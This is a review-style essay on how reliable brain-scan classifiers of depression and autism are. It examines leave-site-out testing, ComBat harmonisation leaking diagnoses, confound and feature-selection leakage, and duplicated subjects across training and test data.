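Qin, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Using graph convolutional network to characterize individuals with major depressive disorder*, found no fall in accuracy when they classified depression from functional scans. They trained a graph convolutional network, a neural network that treats brain regions as points and passes information between linked points, on 1,586 people from 16 sites. It was 81.5% accurate in ten-fold cross-validation and 83.1% accurate when they held out each site in turn and trained on the other 15. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.865 to 0.852. Accuracy was 77.8% when they removed the largest site, so the result did not depend on that site alone.

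Accuracy was lower in their subgroup analyses, which used only the two to six sites with more than ten patients of the relevant kind.

| Comparison | Always guessing the larger group | Ten-fold accuracy | Leave-site-out accuracy | Leave-site-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-episode, never medicated, against controls | 63.1% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 0.639 |
| Recurrent against controls | 69.3% | 78.1% | 71.3% | 0.586 |
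| First-episode against recurrent | 62.6% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 0.547 |

In ten-fold cross-validation, recurrent patients were easier to identify than first-episode patients. Qin and colleagues suggest that years of illness and medication had changed recurrent patients' brains more. But on unseen sites the AUC was lower for recurrent patients, which casts doubt on that explanation. The last comparison, between first-episode and recurrent patients, had only two sites, so each classifier was trained on one hospital and tested on the other. It did worse than labelling every patient first-episode.

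Three other teams ran both tests on REST-meta-MDD. *The classification of brain network for major depressive disorder patients* (Zhu, Quan and He, 2023) uses a deeper graph network. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network that retains each brain region's identity. *Disruptions in Cognitive‐Affective Circuitry in Major Depression Disorder* describes a classifier that uses only 24 connections.

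| Study | Sites | Mixed-site accuracy | Leave-site-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 16 | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| *Disruptions in Cognitive‐Affective Circuitry in Major Depression Disorder* | 17 | 79.1% | 75% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16 | 72.1% | 71.4% (plain average over sites) |
| Long and colleagues | 10 | 67.8% | 66.2% |

Within a study, the two tests never differ by much more than four points. Between studies, accuracy ranges from 66% to 83% on largely the same collection, and holding out sites does not explain that difference. Differences in how the teams chose their settings could matter more. Qin and colleagues, for example, used grid search, which tries every combination from a list. If they compared the combinations on the test subjects, both of their scores would be too high, but the gap between them would still be small.

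The results by site from Zhu and colleagues need some caution. Accuracy ran from 56.9% at site 17 to 84.2% at site 11, and the paper calls the procedure "leave-one-site-out 10-fold cross-validation", which joins the names of two different tests. The numbers themselves offer a way to check what was tested. If *s* is the share of patients in a test group, then

accuracy = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × specificity

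At site 21, accuracy was 80.8%, sensitivity 90.8% and specificity 74.2%, which is possible only if about 40% of the test group were patients. But *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 86 patients among the 156 people at site 21, or 55%. Sites 7, 9 and 19 show mismatches of a similar size. Unless the two papers number the sites differently, these rows are not simple tests on everyone at the named site, and the 71.4% is only a rough guide.

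### Why a gap appears in one collection and not in another

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They ran both tests on 18 existing methods and their own, CORE, using ten sites each from ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD. They also used SRPBS, a Japanese collection of patients with depression and controls, which they divided into ten batches by hospital and scanning protocol. The figures below for the existing methods are plain averages of the 18 published accuracies.

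| Collection | People | Existing methods, mixed-site | Existing methods, leave-site-out | CORE, mixed-site | CORE, leave-site-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | 435 | 55.7% | 55.6% | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| REST-meta-MDD | 1,596 | 56.2% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 64.5% |
| SRPBS | 968 | 72.0% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 87.3% |

The existing methods lost almost no accuracy on ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD when whole sites were held out, because site is only weakly related to diagnosis in these samples. Patients make up 39% to 56% of each ABIDE site and 44% to 60% of each REST-meta-MDD site. Predicting diagnosis from site alone is 53.6% accurate in both samples, while giving everyone the same label is 52.0% accurate in ABIDE and 52.9% in REST-meta-MDD. Knowing the site therefore adds less than two percentage points, which is too little to notice when scores vary by several points between test groups. In ENIGMA, some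 cohorts had no controls, so site was a strong predictor of diagnosis and accuracy fell much more.

Adjusting for site beforehand also narrows the gap, as ComBat did in ENIGMA. Abraham and colleagues regressed out site before both of their tests, and Qin and colleagues applied ComBat, so neither team would have seen accuracy fall much even if the raw scans had contained a shortcut. Site adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues describe it only for CORE, and the other 18 methods also show no gap on ABIDE.

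Holding out sites can lower accuracy even when site offers no shortcut to the diagnosis. Every batch in the SRPBS sample has exactly as many patients as controls, and the existing methods still lost 2.4 points. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* offers one reason why scans from an unfamiliar hospital are harder to classify. For each ABIDE site, it identifies the ten patterns of connectivity along which people there differ most. On average these patterns overlapped little between sites (0.195, where 1 would be complete overlap), and classifiers transferred better between sites whose patterns were more alike. The link remained after adjusting for differences in size, age, sex and share of patients, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.044).

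CORE scored four to eight points higher at unseen hospitals than at familiar ones in all three collections. There is no obvious reason why an unfamiliar scanner should make diagnosis easier. With only ten sites, chance may play a part. Wang and colleagues also developed CORE specifically for the leave-site-out test. They followed good practice by tuning it on separate validation sites, but repeatedly improving a method against one kind of test may still favour that test in ways that are hard to trace.

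### How little one site can show

In Abraham and colleagues' results, average accuracy holds when whole sites are held out, but the spread of scores grows. Much of that spread comes from the size of the test groups, so it doesn't by itself show that a classifier works well at some hospitals and badly at others. If a classifier's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* people has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true accuracy of 67%, that is 8.6 points with 30 people and 4.7 with 100, so the score at a site with 30 people could easily be anywhere from 50% to 84%.

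Abraham and colleagues found that accuracy varied twice as much across single-site test groups as across mixed-site ones, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 2.7 points. The smaller size of the single-site groups would produce roughly this doubling even if all hospitals were alike. The mixed-site groups had about 174 people each, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points, while a single site had 54 people on average, which gives 6.4 points.

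Sensitivity and specificity varied more across unseen sites than chance alone would predict. Each depends on about half as many people as accuracy does, so if accuracy varies by 5.4 points, chance should make sensitivity vary by about 8 points and specificity by about 7. They varied by 17 and 12. The classifier seems to have labelled too many people autistic at some hospitals and too few at others, and the two kinds of error partly cancelled out in the accuracy. This would be a serious problem for a clinic, and a table of accuracies alone would not show it.

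Whether a shift of this kind also affects the AUC depends on how researchers compute it. Averaging one AUC per site compares patients only with controls from the same hospital, so it does not matter if all the scores at one hospital are too high. Pooling everyone also compares patients at one hospital with controls at another, so the shift distorts the AUC. *PsyDrift* (2026), an autism method tested on 20 held-out ABIDE samples, averages over sites and notes that the two figures are not interchangeable. Its ± values, unlike those of Abraham and colleagues, describe how much the average changes when the developers retrain the model from five random starting points, so they leave out the variation between hospitals.

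Claims about individual sites are weakest where the sites are smallest. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) lists the accuracy of four methods at each ABIDE site. At the California Institute of Technology, with 15 people, accuracy ranges from 52.8% to 86.7%. The best method classified 13 of the 15 people correctly, and two more mistakes would have lowered its accuracy to 73%. In *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, five models score between 40% and 80% at the same held-out depression site. Papers often use such tables to count the sites where a new method comes first, but that count mostly reflects chance.

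*Information Bottleneck-Guided Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Interpretable Neurodevelopmental Disorder Diagnosis* (2025) finds that accuracy varies much more between held-out sites in ABIDE than in ADHD-200, and attributes this to ABIDE's more varied protocols and participants. That may well be right, but ABIDE's sites are also smaller on average, so their scores would vary more even if the protocols and participants were equally varied.

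### Errors that leave-site-out testing misses

Leave-site-out testing exposes misleading clues that work at one hospital and fail at the next, but not those that work at every hospital. Head movement is an obvious candidate in autism research. Nielsen and colleagues discarded the images during which a participant had moved, and they had to discard significantly more from autistic people than from controls. If that pattern holds at most hospitals, a classifier could use traces of movement to identify autism at a site it was not trained on. Their results give this only limited support, because accuracy rose slightly when they kept only people who still had more than half of their images. The evidence against movement is stronger in depression. Qin and colleagues trained a classifier on measures of head movement alone, and it was 51.3% accurate because it called nearly everyone depressed.

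IQ differences between patients and controls might also explain why a classifier works at held-out sites. Spera, Retico and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Altered Functional Connections in Male Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, selected 190 boys aged 6.5 to 13 from four ABIDE sites, all scanned with their eyes open. The average AUC was 0.75 when they held out one site at a time. At three of the four sites, the autistic boys had significantly lower IQ scores than the controls, so a classifier that had picked up signs of IQ would have worked across those three. But the highest AUC, 0.83, came from the University of Michigan, the one site without a significant difference in IQ. With 48 boys there, this is weak evidence against IQ as the main explanation.

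Researchers can also unknowingly train on data from the same institution as the held-out site, as with the REST-meta-MDD hospitals that count as several sites. In ABIDE I, three institutions supplied two samples each, so a 20-way split like the one in *PsyDrift* leaves another sample from the held-out institution in the training data in six rounds.

Holding out a site also does not protect against test-set tuning. *MUSA*, which presents a classifier for REST-meta-MDD, used a mixed-site split and says that its results are not evidence for unseen centres. It also reports comparing several combinations of features on the same test subjects. Comparing the combinations on held-out sites and reporting the best one would also have given too high a score. Feature selection can cause a similar problem. If a team picks a few connections by comparing all the patients with all the controls before leaving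 sites out, each "unseen" site has already helped to choose the connections. The same leak would raise both the leave-site-out score and the mixed-site score, so the two would look reassuringly close.

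## Can site effects be removed without leaking the diagnosis?

Harmonisation, the statistical adjustment that researchers use to remove site effects, can let data from a held-out site influence a classifier before it is tested on that site. Many teams harmonise the whole dataset before splitting people into training and test groups. Whether this does harm depends mostly on whether the adjustment also uses the diagnoses.

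### From site averages to ComBat

For each connection, the simplest correction subtracts each site's average from everyone at that site, then adds back the average of the whole collection. This removes part of the difference between patients and controls when sites differ in their share of patients. Suppose site A has 80 patients and 20 controls, site B has the reverse, the scanners are identical, and a connection averages 0.40 in patients and 0.30 in controls. Site A then averages 0.38 and site B 0.32, only because A has more patients. The correction removes this gap as if it were a scanner effect, which shrinks the difference between all patients and all controls from 0.10 to 0.064. If A had only patients and B only controls, the difference would vanish. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of correction methods, calls the task "fundamentally ill-posed" when site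 and biology overlap in this way.

A regression that includes both site and diagnosis does better, provided that sites have some people from each group, because it estimates the effect of one while holding the other constant. ComBat builds on this idea. Geneticists designed it for small batches of gene-expression data, and brain-imaging researchers adopted it in 2017. For each connection, it assumes that a person's value *y* is

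y = α + Xβ + γ(site) + δ(site) × ε

Here α is the overall average, and X holds the characteristics whose effects the researchers want to keep, such as age and sex. These are the protected variables, and β measures their effects. The site contributes a shift, γ, and a stretch, δ. The last term, ε, is the person's own deviation from what the rest of the model predicts. The stretch matters in ABIDE, where short recordings make connectivity values scatter more widely at some sites than at others. The corrected value is

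y* = (y − α − Xβ − γ)/δ + α + Xβ

ComBat subtracts everything the model predicts, rescales what remains so that every site has the same variance, and adds back the average and the protected effects.

A small site gives unreliable estimates of its own shift, so ComBat pulls each estimate towards the site's average shift across all connections. If γ̂ is the raw estimate for one connection, γ̄ the site's average over all connections, τ² the variance of its shifts between connections and *n* the number of people at the site, the estimate becomes

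γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄)/(nτ² + δ²)

Suppose that, after ComBat has put all connections on a common scale, a site's raw shift is 0.5, its average shift is 0.1, τ² is 0.04 and δ is 1. ComBat uses a shift of 0.30 if the site has 25 people and 0.46 if it has 250, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the site's shift. It shrinks δ in a similar way. Since the estimates of the shift and δ depend on each other, the program updates them in turn until both stop changing. Bayer and colleagues warn that this shrinkage treats large and small sites unequally, and that ComBat removes any real difference that overlaps with site if the researchers have not listed its cause among the protected variables.

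### How the diagnosis gets into the scans

That warning is a good reason to protect the diagnosis, and earlier studies have typically done so, according to *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025). This makes sense when comparing group averages, since the researchers already know who is ill. In a test of a classifier, though, the diagnosis is what the classifier has to predict.

In the example above, α is 0.30, the control average, and β is 0.10, the extra amount in patients. Suppose a third site, C, has scans that average 0.50. ComBat estimates C's shift by subtracting the average it expects given C's share of patients. If 80% of the people at C are patients, the expected average is 0.38, so the shift is 0.12 and the corrected scans average 0.38. If only 20% are patients, the expected average is 0.32, so the shift is 0.18 and the same scans average 0.32 after correction. (These figures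 leave out shrinkage.) The corrected average therefore depends on which group is in the majority at C. A classifier trained only on A and B can use this because it has learned that higher values on this connection go with illness, so this shortcut would carry over to a new hospital, where an ordinary site shortcut fails.

A person's own label also enters the corrected value wherever δ differs from 1. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

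y* = (y − γ)/δ + α(1 − 1/δ) + Xβ(1 − 1/δ)

Suppose values at site C scatter twice as widely as usual, so δ is 2, and the shift is still 0.12. If the researchers label a person there with a reading of 0.50 as a control, the corrected value is (0.50 − 0.30 − 0.12)/2 + 0.30 = 0.34. If they label the same person as a patient, it is (0.50 − 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.12)/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.39. The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the label. At this site the correction halves the scatter between people but leaves the gap between patients and controls unchanged. Nobody could do that to unlabelled scans, because dividing them by two would shrink both.

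A shift of this size matters little on one connection, but a classifier combines thousands. If the label moved 400 independent connections by a tenth of a standard deviation each, their sum would separate the groups by 0.1 × √400 = 2 standard deviations, enough for 84% accuracy. Real connections are heavily correlated, so the gain would be smaller in practice. The leak can occur even if the illness has no effect on the brain, because patients and controls in any finite sample differ slightly by chance, and β picks up those differences. At sites where δ is below 1, the term has the opposite sign, so the leak can sometimes lower a score.

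A practical test is whether a clinic could apply the correction to a new patient. If X includes diagnosis, it could not, because the formula needs a value for X and the patient has no diagnosis yet. *ComBat-Predict enhances generalizability of neuroimaging models to new sites* addresses the separate problem of a new scanner by estimating the site terms, γ and δ, from as few as 3 to 20 people there. Even with those estimates, a correction with diagnosis in X would still need a label for each patient.

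Software may have encouraged the mistake. Bayer and colleagues note that one widely used version of ComBat had no way to fit the model on training data and apply it to test data, although a later version added this. Fitting on the training data alone still leaks the diagnosis if the researchers protect it, because they then need the test subjects' labels to apply the correction.

### What the leak is worth

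In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this leak on four prediction tasks, none of them autism or depression. They used neuroHarmonize, a version of ComBat that can also model curved age trends. For each task, they built one sample where site and outcome were strongly linked and another where they were independent. In the linked dementia sample, one site had 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls, and the other had the reverse. For sex, they used two brain-scan datasets, one with 95% women and the other with 5%. The sepsis task used blood tests, not scans, from 20 hospital sites. For age, they drew four datasets from separate age ranges.

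The table gives results for the linked samples. The "target" is whatever the model had to predict.

| Correction | Sex (AUC) | Dementia or impairment (AUC) | Survival of sepsis (AUC) | Age (average error, years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.2 |
| Fitted on everyone, target protected | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| Fitted on training data, test labels needed to apply it | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4.3 |
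| Fitted on training data, target unprotected | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 15.9 |
| PrettYharmonize (no test labels) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.1 |

Standard harmonisation improved on the raw data only when it used the test subjects' labels. Without them, it removed much of the signal along with the site effects, and the age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. The same loss may have contributed to the fall in accuracy after ComBat in ENIGMA. In the samples where site and outcome were independent, no scheme was clearly better than pooling the data. The AUCs for each task differed by no more than about 0.03, and the age errors were all between 6.0 and 6.3 years.

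The leak improved the results less than the title might suggest. It added about 0.03 to the AUC for dementia and for sepsis, and almost nothing for sex, which could already be predicted almost perfectly from the scans. The largest gain was in predicting age, where the average error fell by about two years.

PrettYharmonize, Nieto and colleagues' proposed alternative, never uses the test person's real label. It corrects the person's data twice, once as if they were a patient and once as if they were a control, and passes both versions to a trained classifier. A second model, trained on people whose labels were available, turns the two resulting scores into a prediction. On simulated data that contained site effects but no real signal, an ordinary classifier scored 75 to 83% balanced accuracy, while PrettYharmonize scored 52 to 59%, close to the 50% that a perfect correction would give.

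PrettYharmonize's scores in the table are harder to interpret. In the linked dementia sample, a rule that used only the site would be right for 200 of 220 people, or 91%, while PrettYharmonize reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. In the sepsis sample, the same rule would be about 98% accurate. PrettYharmonize needs each test person's site to correct the data, so some of its advantage over uncorrected data could come from predicting the outcome from the site. This would also explain why its AUC for sepsis fell from 0.86 to 0.71 when site and outcome were independent, although the AUC also fell for the uncorrected data and for the two schemes that used test labels.

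In *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that current ways of combining harmonisation with machine learning either leak data, leave site effects behind or weaken real biological signal. Their method, MIRTH, harmonises the test data using statistically imputed outcomes instead of the true ones. They tested it on simulations and on brain volumes from two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

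### Corrections that use no labels

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted age, attention problems and reasoning scores from the functional connectivity of children and young people. When they fitted the site correction ComBat on everyone, including the test subjects, the correlation between predicted and true scores changed by at most 0.01.

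This does not contradict Nieto and colleagues, because the ComBat formula that Rosenblatt and colleagues used has no Xβ term, so it could leak information about the test subjects' scans but not about their outcomes. The sites in each collection had also followed similar scanning protocols, and leaving out site correction changed the correlations by no more than 0.02, so there was little site effect to remove. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that the leak would probably be large if one site had scanned the patients and another the controls.

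ABIDE is a harder test of a label-free correction because its sites never shared a protocol. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, rescaled each connection to have the same average and spread at every site. They ran their leave-site-out test on 871 people twice, once leaving the held-out site uncorrected and once correcting it with its own unlabelled scans.

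| Model | AUC, held-out site uncorrected | AUC, corrected with its own scans |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.648 | 0.646 |
| Logistic regression | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| Support vector machine | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Random forest | 0.628 | 0.658 |

Of these four differences, only the random forest's was statistically significant. Ubaida and colleagues count using the held-out scans as leakage in a broad sense, but do not call it illegitimate. The higher scores are realistic for a clinic that has first scanned a group of local people, but up to about three points too high for one that has not.

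Protecting the diagnosis during site correction does not always inflate group differences. Reardon, Li and Hu (2021), in *Improving Between-Group Effect Size for Multi-Site Functional Connectivity Data*, applied ComBat to 850 people from ABIDE, with age, sex and diagnosis as protected variables. Autistic people made up less than a fifth of the sample at four of the 15 sites, so the diagnosis could have leaked. Yet ComBat, like ordinary regression on site, reduced the difference between autistic people and controls by up to 11.4% on connections that earlier studies had linked to autism. Subtracting a single average per site, taken over all people and all connections, increased it by 2.9 to 5.3%. But this comparison covers only a few connections, so it would not show whether a classifier was adding up small label-dependent shifts across thousands of them.

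### When removing a confound adds information

Researchers also regress out other unwanted influences (confounds), such as age or a second illness. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, found that with a non-linear classifier this can leak information about the confound into the data, even if researchers fit the regression on the training data alone.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no measurement, coded 1 or 0. Suppose 50.0% of one group and 50.2% of another have a 1, so the measurement barely distinguishes the groups. Regression on group subtracts each group's average, so the values become −0.500 and 0.500 in the first group and −0.502 and 0.498 in the second. Every value now identifies the group exactly. A decision tree, which classifies people using a series of thresholds, can detect such tiny differences, though a linear classifier probably cannot. In a similar simulation,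 Hamdan and colleagues swapped two values of a balanced yes-or-no measurement, and the AUC rose from 0.52 to 1.0 after the regression.

One study tested the worst case by using the outcome itself as the confound. In a set of bank records, regressing the outcome out of the measurements raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the typical corrected measurement still correlated at 0.99 with the original. The researchers then shuffled every measurement between people before the regression, which destroys any real link to the outcome. The AUC was still 0.98, so the regression must have supplied the information about the outcome.

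Regressing out a real confound can also leak the diagnosis, though less strongly than regressing out the outcome itself. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to recognise ADHD from the speech of 126 people. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and depression score. The depression score, which was higher in people with ADHD, caused most of the leak, so a clinic using this classifier would largely be diagnosing ADHD from depression. When they regressed out that score alone, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they had shuffled the speech measurements first.

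Functional connectivity is probably less vulnerable. The problem was worst for measurements with few possible values or lopsided distributions, and it did not appear in a simulation with random bell-shaped measurements. Correlations after Fisher's transformation take many values and are roughly bell-shaped. When the confound is the site, the damage is also limited, because the regression can leak only which site a person comes from. In ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD, site alone predicts the diagnosis with at most about 56% accuracy. This limit does not apply if the researchers also included the diagnosis in the correction.

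### The 96.9% result on REST-meta-MDD

Luo and colleagues reported 96.9% accuracy on a collection where other teams that also held out sites reached 66 to 83%. They described each person by 360 numbers, four for each of 90 brain regions. The four measures are regional homogeneity (how alike neighbouring voxels behave), degree centrality (how strongly a region connects to the rest of the brain), the share of the signal's power at low frequencies, and the correlation between each region and its mirror image in the other half of the brain. They ran ComBat on the dataset, then split people at random into training and test groups and trained a classifier that combines the outputs of simpler ones.

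The result also held in a leave-site-out test. At 11 of the 25 sites, the classifier labelled all 616 people correctly, although one of those sites had only controls. At site 1, accuracy was only 66.2% and the classifier missed two-thirds of the patients. Luo and colleagues suggest that a different voxel size there may be the reason.

The high accuracy does not depend much on the design of the combined classifier. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard method that models how measurements vary together in each group, reached 93.0% on the same data. The combined classifier reached only 54 to 59% with any one of the four measures alone, but regional homogeneity and low-frequency power together gave 94.6%. One possible reason is that both measures vary a lot between people in a shared way, which hides a small difference between patients and controls until a classifier compares the two measures.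 That difference could be a real sign of depression or an artifact of the processing.

ComBat is an obvious possible source of leakage, because Luo and colleagues ran it before splitting the data. If diagnosis was among the protected variables, each test subject's label influenced that subject's corrected data. But they do not state which variables they protected, either in the paper or in the supplementary notes on the method. If they protected none, or only age and sex, ComBat had no access to the diagnoses and could not explain a gain of this size.

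Some of the paper's supplementary results are hard to explain by a label leak. When sites 2, 8, 15, 16, 18 and 23 were held out together, the combined classifier scored 95.9%, but the two simpler classifiers it combines scored only 71.4% and 71.7%, down from 81.9% and 93.0% in the mixed-site test. A label leak in the corrected data should have helped all three at the unseen sites. It is also hard to see how combining two classifiers could beat both by 24 points, so the combining step deserves as much scrutiny as ComBat. The cause of the 96.9% score has not been established.

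The leave-site-out test cannot show whether the diagnosis leaked. If ComBat introduced the diagnoses into the data, it did so before Luo and colleagues set a site aside, so the held-out scans carried traces of their own labels. The code is public, so anyone with access to the data could check which variables ComBat protects. They could also shuffle the diagnoses at random within each site before running ComBat and repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels. Without leakage, the classifier should score close to the site-only baseline of about 56%, and a score well above that would show that the procedure leaks.

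## How does information about the test subjects get into the model?

Site correction is only one of the steps at which a classifier can pick up information about its test subjects. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews of data leakage in 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. They consider this a minimum because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. They sort the errors into eight types, most of which can easily arise with brain scans.

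| Type of leakage | An example from brain imaging |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Reporting accuracy on the people used for training |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Running ComBat on everyone, with the diagnosis protected |
| Selecting features on training and test data together | Choosing connections by comparing all patients with all controls |
| Duplicates | The same scan listed twice under different numbers |
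| Features the model should not have | A questionnaire score that itself defines the diagnosis |
| Temporal leakage | Predicting relapse after training on data from later years |
| Dependence between training and test samples | Two scans of one person on opposite sides of the split |
| Test people unlike those the claim is about | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

The last example is a real case that Kapoor and Narayanan cite. Borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out of a study makes the task easier. Test-set tuning has no row of its own, but like the errors in the first four rows, it breaks the rule that no step of building a model may use the test data.

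### Choosing connections with the test subjects' diagnoses

When a team selects connections using the whole sample before splitting it, the test subjects' diagnoses help to choose the classifier's inputs. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effects of this error and four others in more than 400 versions of their analysis. Their four collections of scans ranged from about 400 people to nearly 8,000. In the version without these errors, they selected the 5% of connections that correlated most strongly with a trait among the training subjects and fitted a linear model to them. They scored it mainly by *r*, the correlation between predicted and true values among the people held out. The table gives the results for one of the smaller collections, Human Connectome Project Development.

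| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* in the sound analysis | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Change from selecting connections on everyone | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Change from entering 20% of the subjects twice | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Change from splitting up families | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Change from regressing out age, sex and head movement on everyone | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

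The valid analysis could not predict attention problems at all. When the researchers selected connections using data from everyone, including the test subjects, the same method reached *r* = 0.48, which looks like a respectable finding.

Sampling error is enough to produce such a result. Rosenblatt and colleagues had attention scores for 462 people and 35,778 connections to choose from. Even if none of the connections were related to attention, a correlation computed from 462 people would typically differ from zero by about 0.05, and the strongest 5%, nearly 1,800 connections, would all have correlations above 0.09 or below −0.09. Because the test subjects' data were used to compute these chance correlations, the correlations hold among the test subjects too, and a model that combines 1,800 of them can predict those subjects' scores. The correlations would not hold in new people.

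The error inflated performance most where the true signal was weakest, and made almost no difference for age, which connectivity predicts well. The inflation was smallest in the collection of nearly 8,000 people, probably because any large training set drawn from it leads to much the same choice of connections. ABIDE I has about 1,000 people and a weak signal, so it is relatively vulnerable on both counts. The leak also changed the model's weights, which correlated with those of the sound model at only 0.39 to 0.72, so a paper with this error may be wrong about which brain connections matter.

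Rosenblatt and colleagues think feature-selection leakage is probably rare in the literature, but they describe a well-known 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thinking in young people. Other researchers removed the leak and found no predictive power left, and the paper has since been retracted.

The error seems to be common in research on depression treatment. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) re-examined the studies in a meta-analysis of how well brain MRI predicts whether a patient will improve. At least 20 of the MRI studies, or 45%, described procedures consistent with choosing variables using data from all subjects, including the test subjects. Excluding the suspect studies lowered the pooled log diagnostic odds ratio from 2.53 to 2.02, which for a test with equal sensitivity and specificity is a fall from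 about 78% correct to 73%. Leakage may not be the only reason for the fall, since the excluded studies could differ from the others in other ways, and the re-examination relied on the studies' published descriptions.

Steps that use the test subjects' data but not their diagnoses seem to inflate results much less than steps that use the diagnoses. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), which used gene-activity data on Parkinson's disease, selecting measurements by diagnosis before the train/test split took a model from chance level to near-perfect accuracy, while selecting them without the diagnosis had no effect. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared sound and leaky versions of the same analyses on 2,047 tabular datasets with one row per case. Rescaling the columns or extracting principal components using all cases, including the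 test cases, never raised the AUC by more than 0.005.

Roth's result is less reassuring for brain scans than it looks because, by Roth's own account, this kind of bias grows with the ratio of columns to rows. A typical dataset in Roth's collection had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. In the 871-person version of ABIDE with 19,900 connections, the ratio is about 23. Even selecting features by the outcome caused almost no bias in Roth's typical datasets, and it added only 0.018 to the AUC where the ratio exceeded 0.1. Rosenblatt and colleagues found much larger effects in data shaped like ABIDE, so their results are the better guide for this field.

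### One person on both sides of the split

A test subject's data can also enter training directly if researchers divide scans, or pieces of scans, between the training and test sets instead of dividing people. Many teams cut each recording into short windows to get more training examples. Windows from one person resemble each other much more than they resemble another person's, so a model trained on some of them can label the rest correctly by matching them to that person's training windows.

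*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* measures this effect in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers trained the same type of classifier under both ways of splitting the data, using recordings from 121 people in a study of ADHD and 149 in a study of Parkinson's disease.

| Study | Windows split at random | Each person's windows kept together |
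|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

About 35 points of balanced accuracy came from recognising people, and the remaining accuracy was not far above chance. Research on Alzheimer's disease has a similar problem when slices of a single brain image end up in both the training and test sets. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* lists this slice-wise splitting as a concern, and cites earlier work that found potential leakage in more than half of the neural-network studies it surveyed.

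Networks trained on fMRI connectivity memorise people too. When Ubaida and colleagues trained a graph network on half of their ABIDE participants, it was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on that half than on the other. They then used only the network's output probabilities to predict who had been in the training half, with an AUC of 0.71. This was higher than the network's AUC of 0.61 for predicting autism.

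These figures give a rough rule for how much duplicates raise accuracy. If a classifier is about 30 percentage points more accurate on people in its training data, and a share *d* of the test subjects are also in that data, accuracy rises by about 30 × *d* points. The gain is about six points if 20% of the test subjects are duplicates, and about 30 points, close to the EEG result, if all of them are.

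The gain depends on how well a model can memorise individuals. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' four collections, entering 20% of the subjects twice raised *r* by up to 0.45 for a support vector method, but by at most 0.17 for a simpler method that sums the selected connections. Roth found that duplicates helped decision trees, which can isolate single cases, much more than naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each group. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not test neural networks, but expect them to be more susceptible.

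In ABIDE, the known risk comes from 38 people in the first release whom two institutions scanned again for the second. The two releases and these repeat scans total about 2,200 scans, 76 of them from those 38 people if each has one repeat. In five-fold cross-validation with scans assigned at random, about 61 of the 76 would have the person's other scan in the training data. That is 2.8% of all scans, so by the rule of thumb the overlap adds less than one point of accuracy. It would add about one point if a model were trained on ABIDE I and tested on ABIDE II without removing the repeats. The effect could be much larger in a study that used only data from those two institutions, but it can't explain high scores on the full collections.

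Splitting relatives between training and test data has had little effect in practice, unlike splitting one person's scans, even though relatives share genes and often a home. Most people in Rosenblatt and colleagues' datasets had no relative in them, so the researchers also analyzed 563 pairs of twins alone. Separating the twins still raised *r* by only 0.02 to 0.04. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* reports a similar check on the Human Connectome Project, which recruited many twins and siblings. Keeping families together lowered the AUC only from 0.914 to 0.908.

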